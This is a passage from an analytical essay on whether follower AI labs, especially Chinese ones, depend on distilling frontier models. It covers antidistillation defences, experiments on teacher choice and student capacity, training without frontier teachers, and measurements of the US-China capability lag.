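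$$p_{\text{released}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times p_{\text{small}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a good next step in a proof a probability of 0.8 and a poor alternative 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At the setting used for GSM8K, *γ* = 0.65, the released model would choose the good step only about 40 per cent of the time. Its text is therefore closer to what a small model would have written anyway.

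Both defences worked well against a student that weighted all the examples equally, but much less well against one that gave more weight to the examples that most improved its performance on other problems.

| Defence | Teacher's GSM8K score | Ordinary student | Student that weights examples | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times as long |
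| Blending with a small model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times as long |

Altering the text lowers the accuracy of the provider's own model by 5 or 6 points and that of the more careful student by 5 to 7. This is a poor tradeoff if paying customers get the same altered text, but it may be acceptable if the provider can identify distillers and alter only the text they receive.

A third defence, by Ma and colleagues, rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it. They reported that it reduced a student's GSM8K score from 58 per cent to 9 per cent without harming the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues found that the rewriting had cut the examples' median length from 240 words to two. The defence had mostly deleted the reasoning, which is consistent with the poor results from training on answers alone.

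### Students learn what the prompts cover

Early evidence on imitating commercial models was discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the students were no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had missed the errors in their answers.

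The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one of the tests, which asks for facts from Wikipedia. A student trained on these improved sharply and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test, so copying one narrow ability was feasible. The researchers thought that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take a far larger and more varied dataset, closer in size to pretraining data, and that effort would be better spent on improving the base model.

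Their pessimism about broad imitation applies less today. Even at a low estimate of 1,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain nearly 200 times as much text as their largest dataset. Current base models are also much stronger, and the teacher models' answers contain more reasoning.

Later experiments confirm that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for teaching a 7B Qwen model to reason. In each, they changed one step of the recipe and trained the student on 31,600 examples. With the same teacher and number of examples, students trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 39 per cent across eight tests, while those trained on the worst averaged 22. Asking the teacher for 16 different answers to each question was a good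 way to enlarge the dataset.

The final dataset, OpenThoughts 3, had 1.2 million examples. A 7B student trained on it averaged 55 per cent across 12 tests, compared with 43 for DeepSeek's own 7B student of R1. A model of that size could therefore learn more by imitation than DeepSeek's student had. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams run tests. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33 per cent on GPQA, but its score in the table above is 49.

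The same holds for agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 examples from each. Students' scores on a sample of 100 real software bugs ranged from 0 to 32 per cent depending on the source. When they enlarged the dataset from 31,600 examples to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, the student barely improved. It kept improving when they also had a model rewrite some of the tasks in thousands of different ways.

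Ten million answers to well-chosen tasks could therefore be worth more to a follower than thirty million to repetitive ones.

### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Several experiments support Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. In the OpenThoughts project, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored 9 points higher on a coding test, 8 higher on GPQA and 23 higher on engineering entrance exam problems. A student trained on QwQ's answers to mathematics questions averaged 44 per cent, and one trained on R1's answers to the same kinds of questions averaged 42.

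The difference is larger for agents. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models carry out the same tasks in a computer terminal. They kept about 8,100 tasks that all four had completed and trained Qwen students on each model's record of its work. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks.

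| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Score of 8B student | Score of 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best agent but the worst teacher, and DeepSeek was the worst agent but the best teacher. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek's records showing more of the process. For example, DeepSeek more often inspected a file before changing it. It made a relevant inspection before 13 per cent of its actions, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude. A student that copies Claude's short, direct solutions learns what to do in those cases, but not how to find out what a new case requires.

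To test this, Yang and colleagues excluded some of DeepSeek's turns from training. The 32B student scored 17.2 per cent when they excluded turns containing relevant inspections, and 19.1 per cent when they excluded an equal number at random. Inspecting files therefore seems to help, but a difference of 2 points can explain only part of DeepSeek's 5-point advantage over Claude as a teacher. In another test, a 32B student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts scored 16.1 per cent, slightly better than the one trained on 8,100 of Claude's successes.

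Raoof and colleagues found something similar when they compared five candidate teachers. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the weakest student, which scored 3.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The best student scored 8.6 per cent and came from a compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-4.7. The comparison favoured GLM-4.7, though, because the researchers had used it as the teacher when selecting the tasks. The OpenThoughts result does not have this problem, because that team developed its recipe with R1 as the teacher and still got a better student from QwQ.

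In *CLI-Universe* (2026), the choice between two strong open-weight teachers made little difference. A 32B Qwen student scored 33.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench after training on 6,000 examples from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and 31.2 per cent after training on the same number from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both scores are well above that of the best student in Yang's comparison, which again suggests that good tasks can matter more than the choice of teacher.

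These results favour the view that followers can replace Claude and GPT with open-weight models, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that all four teachers could complete. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes a frontier model's greatest advantage as a teacher, the ability to demonstrate tasks that weaker models cannot do.

Second, both closed models in these experiments hide their raw reasoning. Claude may have needed fewer turns because it did more of the work in that hidden reasoning. A distiller who could see it might find Claude a much better teacher. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because R1 and QwQ show theirs in full. Lambert's post suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil because researchers can modify and experiment with them.

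An open-weight teacher may also pass on what it learned from a closed one. Most of the open-weight teachers in these experiments come from labs that the September advisory accuses of distilling American models. If the accusation is right, these experiments show that a follower doesn't need direct access to Claude, but not that it could have done as well if nobody had distilled Claude.

### Limits set by the student

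A teacher can also be too good for its student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study from Apple, used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. They improved as the teacher improved, but beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. The researchers call this the capacity gap, and it arises because a better teacher's predictions are harder for a small model to match.

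They also worked out when distillation is worth doing. Without a teacher, a model's loss follows a regular pattern as it grows:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. More parameters or more data shrink the second part towards zero.

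In experiments that measured how well models predict ordinary text, distillation brought a student's loss down with less compute, but it couldn't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both had enough data or compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rose with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. A follower with few chips and access to somebody else's model meets the second condition and may well meet the first. However, the results may not carry over to reasoning or agent work, and customers of closed models don't receive the full probabilities that these students learned from.

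Compounding errors set another limit, especially for agents. If a student goes wrong in one turn out of 20, it completes a 4-turn task without error 81 per cent of the time, but a 30-turn task only 21 per cent of the time. If it can notice and repair half its mistakes, its success rate on the 30-turn task rises to 47 per cent. This may be why students learn more from a teacher that keeps checking its work.

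Practice with its own attempts also helps a student, and can replace many of the teacher's examples. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8B student on 10,000 of the teacher's examples and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. It averaged 27.9 per cent across seven tests, compared with 27.4 per cent for a student that had imitated 100,000 examples.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

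Most of these students remain far below their teachers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while its best student in the matched comparison scored 21 per cent. But a student can surpass its teacher. Some students in the Apple experiments, which included students larger than their teachers, predicted text better than their teachers did.

One way to get a student past its teacher's usual level is to train it only on the teacher's best answers. If a teacher solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, 16 attempts give an 81 per cent chance of at least one correct solution. A lab that can check answers automatically can keep only the correct ones, so the student trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. How much this helps is unclear. In *CLI-Universe*, training only on successful attempts raised the student's score from 28 per cent to 33, but Guha and colleagues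 tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant benefit.

Olmo 3 is a fuller example, because the team published the model's scores at each stage of post-training. Olmo was first trained to imitate about 2.25 million examples, whose reasoning came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team then tried adding reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model than Olmo at that stage, but this made Olmo worse. They concluded that Olmo was approaching "saturation on learning from imitation".

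The Olmo team got some value from Qwen3's answers by pairing each one with an answer from a tiny Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and training Olmo to prefer the better of the two. This method, called preference tuning, teaches the student from the difference between better and worse answers. The last training stage was reinforcement learning, which the team later extended to produce Olmo 3.1.

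| Test | After imitation | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% | 37.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 56.7% | 67.3% |

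Preference tuning brought Olmo level with Qwen3 in mathematics, and reinforcement learning then put it clearly ahead. Olmo also far surpassed Qwen3 at following instructions. It stayed behind Qwen3 in coding and science, where the extra reinforcement learning did not help. So a student can overtake one of its teachers in areas where it can train on answers that can be checked, and still trail in others.

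This counts against the claim that a follower must stop near its teacher's level. However, Qwen3 32B was far below the frontier. Surpassing it is much easier than surpassing the newest Claude, because other labs had already shown how to build models of that quality and much of the necessary data was public.

### From small students to near-frontier ones

The largest student in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters. Meituan's trillion-parameter model is about 30 times as large, and a leading Chinese lab starts post-training from a far better base model than any of these students did. Such a model could gain more or less from distillation than these results suggest.

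Large gains by weak models may exaggerate what a near-frontier model would gain from distillation. Llama-3.2-3B went from 1 per cent to over 50 on GSM8K because it began with almost no ability to present a solution. A near-frontier model already has that ability and has learned most of what it could from another model's ordinary answers. Olmo 3 reached the point of having little left to learn from ordinary answers with a teacher only somewhat better than itself.

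On the other hand, a large student might learn things from a frontier model that a small one cannot. If the capacity gap explains why the best models are poor teachers, it should matter less as students grow. Yang and colleagues found weak evidence of this. An 8B student trained on DeepSeek's outputs scored 1.9 times as high as one trained on Claude's, but at 32B it scored only 1.3 times as high. They tested only these two sizes, but if the trend continued, Claude would be the better teacher for a large enough student.

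The experiments also lack a clean baseline, because most of these students began as Qwen models, which Alibaba had already trained partly on other models' outputs. A student that gains little from a new teacher may have learned similar material earlier. Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the final performance comes from Qwen3's original training, because all their imitation experiments start from that model.

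The experiments are most informative about tasks that several models can already do. For those tasks, an open-weight teacher seems to work as well as a closed one, and good prompts matter at least as much as the teacher. The experiments are much less informative about tasks that only the newest frontier model can do, such as the hardest physics problems in CritPt. For those, a follower cannot use a weaker model as the teacher, because the weaker model never finds the answer.

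## Whether followers can train without a frontier teacher

A follower lab that loses access to Claude and GPT has four other sources of training data: its model's attempts at tasks the lab can check, answers from its own models, open-weight models used as teachers, and human experts. Labs already use all four. The sources differ in cost and in how capable a lab's own model must be before they work.

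### Learning to reason from a bare base model

While developing R1, DeepSeek built an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company started with the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers and keeping to the format, regardless of how the model reasoned.

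As in the earlier grading example, the training signal for each attempt was its score minus the group's average, but DeepSeek also divided this by the group's standard deviation, which makes rare successes count for more. Ignoring the credit for format, each correct attempt gets a signal of +1.7 if four of the 16 attempts are correct, and +3.9 if only one is.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. (The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0 per cent, which later work such as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still uses.) The model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not given it any examples of a model checking its own work.

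But R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, probably because its base model was trained mainly on those two languages and R1-Zero was not rewarded for readability or for sticking to one language. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, since its reinforcement learning used only tasks with checkable answers.

DeepSeek therefore started R1 with a few thousand worked examples. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) noted that the exact make-up of this set was unknown, so outsiders could not rule out that another company's model had produced some of it. According to the revised version of DeepSeek's paper, the examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each question and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the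 same style, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of the base model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate most of a much larger set of examples, trained another fresh copy of the base model on that set, and applied reinforcement learning again to produce R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after starter examples | After first round of reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
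|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at mathematics and worse at science, so the later stages mostly made the model more usable. But the starter examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 per cent to 59.0 per cent without any reinforcement learning.

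DeepSeek could probably have used a frontier model's reasoning traces instead of training R1-Zero. That training run took about eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000. The figure excludes the base model and the failed experiments. The base model matters a great deal. DeepSeek had tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

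### Had the base model already learned from other AI systems?

DeepSeek used no teacher in R1-Zero's post-training, but the web data used to train its base model included answers from OpenAI models, as the company acknowledged to the *Nature* referees. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model already shows occasionally, so those answers could have supplied the reasoning that it then brought out. DeepSeek says that reasoning in the pretraining data helps the model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can then select.

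To test this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's post-trained version and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, which did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, it solved 18.1 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's version. Reinforcement learning therefore works without traces from reasoning models. But the test does not rule out that the base model was trained on ordinary ChatGPT answers, which were common on the web by mid-2024.

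Microsoft tried to train a model without frontier models' outputs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the trillion-parameter model, which the company trained from scratch and released in June. Microsoft did not generate any of the pretraining text with language models, and it tried to filter AI-written text out of the pages it collected. It also excluded Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Reinforcement learning then began from a model that, according to Microsoft, had not been trained on any reasoning traces.

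The finished model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, which relies on Microsoft's tests, places it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.6) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.1) but behind Claude Opus 4.6 (99.8). The model trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science and agentic coding.

The filtering probably missed some AI-written text. Microsoft's web data runs to September 2025, eight months after R1's release, and by then people had posted many reasoning traces online. The result is therefore good evidence that a lab does not need to collect a rival's outputs, but weaker evidence that it could do as well if no AI-written text existed. The first point matters more for a follower that loses API access, because it can still use text from the web.

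MAI-Thinking-1 also did not reach the frontier. Anthropic released the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the same month. Microsoft is unusually rich for a follower, and it used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pretraining. It had distilled OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 to train its earlier Phi models, so it already had experience with the shortcut it was giving up.

Training was harder without traces. Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, explains that a model with no examples to imitate makes worse early attempts, gets noisier rewards and has more chances to collapse. Several of Microsoft's early runs collapsed, although the company blames small numerical errors in its software, which better starting examples would not have fixed. Microsoft kept costs down by capping answers at 8,000 tokens at first and raising the limit in stages to 128,000.

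### A lab's own models as teachers

After a training run collapsed, Microsoft trained a fresh copy of the model on reasoning traces from that run, then resumed reinforcement learning. It did the same whenever it had a better base model. A lab therefore has to teach a model to reason from scratch only once, and can then train each new generation on traces from an earlier one. Microsoft found that about a million traces were enough for the new model to match the earlier one. Using many more brought little benefit and could make the new model explore less.

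Labs can also produce worked examples by rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a check. Suppose a lab has 10,000 programming tasks and its model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts. With 100 attempts at each task, it generates a million answers and keeps about 20,000. The chance of at least one success on a given task is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

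so about 8,700 tasks end up with a correct solution to train on. If training on these raises the success rate to 10 per cent, only 20 attempts per task give about the same coverage in the next round, at a fifth of the cost.

This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the model succeeds 4 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 2 per cent, but only about 4,900 tasks get a solution. The lab would get no solutions for the other half, which are the tasks where it most needs a teacher. The check can also let through bad reasoning, because a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time.

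Tasks this hard are also little use for reinforcement learning. Microsoft first had its model attempt each problem 16 times, and dropped problems with a success rate outside 5 to 80 per cent. It then had the model attempt the rest 128 times each, and trained only on those it solved 10 to 80 per cent of the time. A problem that the model solves 2 per cent of the time would almost never pass both filters, so the lab would have to wait for the model to improve or get solutions some other way.

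A lab can make training data cheaply when its own model can already do the tasks. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to make about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1, and added 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek says creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, worth about $10,000. Buying the 4.3 billion tokens in the finished examples would cost about $129,000 at the $30 per million that Thompson gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough, because the prices come from different years and the $10,000 covers only chip rental. But it suggests that a follower with a good model would buy a frontier model's answers mainly for tasks its own model fails.

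Smaller models gain more from a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6 per cent when trained on R1's outputs instead. But a lab can use its own larger models as teachers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on outputs from its two flagship models.

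### Combining specialists

Labs that train separate specialist models can combine them into a single student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A lab might use reinforcement learning to train one copy of its model on coding, another on mathematics and a third on using a web browser. The student then attempts tasks of every kind. A teacher scores each token the student writes, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and the teacher for each task is the specialist in that kind of task.

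The method is meant to stop gains in one field from causing losses in another, which *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw effect". The KAT-Coder team combined five specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. The twelve models could not all fit on the chips at once, so the team kept them in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time. Each task goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists does not increase the computing needed for this stage, although each one still has to be trained first.

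According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and Nvidia also use the method. Claude and GPT cannot be the teachers because the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which customers do not see. A lab's own specialists are therefore more useful for this purpose than a stronger closed model.

Combining specialists does not give a lab abilities that none of them has, so new abilities have to come from each specialist's own training. *Motif 3* (2026) switched off task rewards during this stage, so the student learned only from its seven teachers. Simpler ways of combining specialists may work nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that carefully tuned ordinary distillation matches the on-policy method, and that merging the specialists' parameters recovers most of the gains. Microsoft combined its three specialists by SFT on their traces, followed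 by a short round of reinforcement learning.

### Open-weight teachers

The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company pretrained Inkling itself, on 45 trillion tokens. In the last phase of training, it used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes that post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on the open models' outputs, but that reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts, used most of the post-training compute.

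Inkling shows that a well-funded lab can use an open-weight teacher to get reinforcement learning started. It does not show that such a teacher can take a lab to the frontier, because Thinking Machines was focusing on models that customers can adapt, not on beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. Nobody has published scores for a version of Inkling trained without Kimi's data. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as US officials allege, part of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from Claude.

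Open-weight models are especially attractive to American developers because the frontier labs' terms forbid them from training competing models on outputs from Claude or GPT. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls Kimi a legal path for Inkling that the closed models did not offer. It also cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 per cent two years earlier.

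A developer can keep using a model it has downloaded, but has no guarantee of getting a better one next year. Sequoia notes that Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released, though they had announced no final policy. Such a restriction would hurt Western followers more than Chinese ones.

### Experts and task environments

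For tasks that a lab's own model and the available open models all fail, the remaining source of training data is people. They can write out solutions, or they can write tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. Tasks are usually better value because the model can attempt each one hundreds of times. If an expert charges $200 per task, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million. A million worked solutions at the same price would cost $200 million, two-thirds of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June.

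A lab can also make tasks from existing material. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests. It had one of its own older models write programs to generate new tests, then kept the tests that correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed. Microsoft gathered more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and over 160,000 coding questions, and rewrote multiple-choice questions and proofs as open-ended problems.

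Realistic work is harder to turn into training tasks. An agent fixing a bug needs a copy of the software, the right tools and tests that catch a bad repair. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning of this kind for R1 because checking the results took too long. R1 scored 49.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, whereas its AIME score was double V3's. GPT-5.4 scored about twice as high as Microsoft's model on Terminal-Bench, but Bouchard points out that Microsoft had not trained its model on terminal tasks. Anthropic says Chinese labs most wanted agentic coding from Claude, which makes sense if they lacked good training environments of their own.

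Kevin Xu visited Chinese labs and found that they have few good domestic suppliers of this material. In Interconnected, he also argues that China's large population does not give its labs a data advantage, contrary to common belief. China has plenty of data on manufacturing and supply chains, but no advantage in data on general knowledge or office work.

Large technology companies can give their own labs data such as Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices and ByteDance's videos. This data probably helps most with consumer products and video. A video library contains few worked solutions to hard programming problems, so to match Claude at coding, ByteDance may need expert data nearly as much as Moonshot does.

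The independent labs are also small. Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, says each has at most 100 to 200 people, which leaves few to recruit experts and check their work. Computing power is scarce too. In the same interview, Lambert says one lab spent so long on a single pretraining run that an American adviser would have called it far too risky. Lambert takes this as a sign that the lab's largest cluster was small. Such a lab would struggle to spare chips for generating its own training data.

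### Which labs could afford to switch

How much a lab would lose without a frontier teacher depends on its size and on how close it already is to the frontier.

| Kind of lab | What it could use immediately | What it would need to build or buy |
|---|---|---|
| Lab inside a large technology company, such as Alibaba or ByteDance | Its own models and reinforcement learning | Experts and environments, which its parent company can afford |
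| Leading independent lab, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek | Its own models and reinforcement learning | Experts and environments, at the expense of chips and staff for its next model |
| Smaller developer with a weak base model | Open-weight teachers | Little at first, but it depends on others continuing to release better models |

For mathematics and contest programming, the first two groups already have everything they need to train without a frontier teacher. R1-Zero's training run cost far less than many of the data-collection campaigns alleged by Anthropic would have cost at list prices, and a lab that has completed such a run can reuse the traces. Agentic coding needs more money and probably several months, because the lab must build environments and find people who can tell whether they work. No lab has published how long that takes without a frontier model's help.

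Independent labs near the frontier would have the most trouble training without a frontier teacher. They have the skill to do it, but the tasks their models most need to learn are ones that only frontier models can do, so neither their own models nor open-weight ones can supply the first solutions to train on. Frontier labs face the same difficulty when they attempt something no model can yet do, but they have much more money to spend on experts, environments and repeated attempts.

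## What the US-China gap and past limits on access show

Outsiders can't retrain the leading Chinese labs' models without Claude's or GPT's answers to measure the difference, but the models' release dates and scores are public. These show how far behind the labs have been, whether their scores jumped when a better model to distill became available, and what happened when American companies restricted access.

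### The measured lag

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For early 2026, it used the same index, the ECI, to compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models. The open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points.

Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier advances in jumps, so a small difference in a follower's score can change its lag by months.

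The table below gives the scores of five leading Chinese models. The lag runs from the release of the first American model that scored at least as high. This is a simpler method than Epoch AI's, which never found a lag below four months. The score for Kimi K3 is a preliminary one, calculated by scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | First American model at that level | Lag |
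|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 months |

The best Chinese score barely moved in the second half of 2025, then rose by 9 points in under eight months. These lags are rough estimates. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could be anywhere from level with the frontier to eight months behind.

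Frontier progress has since sped up. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5, and in November it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That is a gain of 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 a year, compared with 15 a year over the previous six months.

When frontier models improve faster, the gap in points widens even if followers do not slow down. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models have been gaining 13.8 points a year. If the best Chinese model had kept that pace after K3, it would have scored about 160 when Fable 5.2 came out. The gap would have doubled from 7 points to 14, but the lag would have grown by only about a month, to 6.6 months, because the frontier had passed 160 only in April.

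The newest comparison of the two countries uses a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), no Chinese model was in the top ten on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a difference of around 3 per cent between the two countries' top models, the lowest on record.

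Much of this swing comes from a change to the test. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July, 10 points more than the best Chinese model scored in December. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60 per cent and that of complex agent tasks to 55 per cent. The gap was already 12 points on the new version. It then grew to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

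### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

If a follower learns from its teacher, the gap between them settles at a fixed size. In the earlier model, where a follower's yearly progress is *s* (its own) plus *kG* (what it learns across a gap of *G* points), it keeps pace with a frontier that climbs *r* points a year when

$$G = \frac{r - s}{k}$$

A follower that relies entirely on distillation can have the same average lag as one that never distils, so the lag alone can't be used to distinguish them. Suppose the frontier climbs 14 points a year and the follower makes no progress of its own (*s* = 0), with *k* = 2. The gap settles at 7 points, or six months of frontier progress. In the earlier compute model, a follower that never distils also stays about six months behind if the leader has 3.3 times as much effective compute.

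A follower that relies on frontier outputs should be closest to the frontier in fields where good answers are easy to collect, and furthest behind where providers block their collection. It should improve faster than its own trend after a much better frontier model comes out, and slow down when it loses access, even if it keeps all its chips. A follower limited by compute should instead be furthest behind in skills that need the largest models and the longest training. It should improve sharply when it gets more chips or trains a bigger model, and a ban on its accounts should have little effect.

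### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which US officials say Moonshot distilled. K3 beat Fable 5 in a public comparison of web designs, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the two countries as level in AI.

K3 trailed Fable 5 on broader measures. scaling01 first estimated K3's ECI score at 158 from its score on Artificial Analysis's index, using the usual relation between the two indexes. When more test results arrived, a direct calculation gave 155.5, with a likely range of 154 to 158. That put K3 about 7 points below Fable 5, so the 37 days between the two releases do not measure how far K3 lagged.

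Estimates of the actual lag depend on the scale and on who is judging:

| Basis of the estimate | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Lambert's judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |

scaling01, who calculated all of these except Lambert's, trusts the ECI more, because Artificial Analysis gave 58 per cent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Interconnects carries Lambert's figure, down from a debated six to nine months before K3. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, settles on six months, with a minimum of four.

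K3's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, as thezvi points out. K3 is also nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, previously the largest open-weight model, and the extra size should have helped it. A large boost from Fable 5 is therefore unlikely. Chinese labs may still have relied steadily on American models, because if they have been distilling all along, the trend line already includes the benefit.

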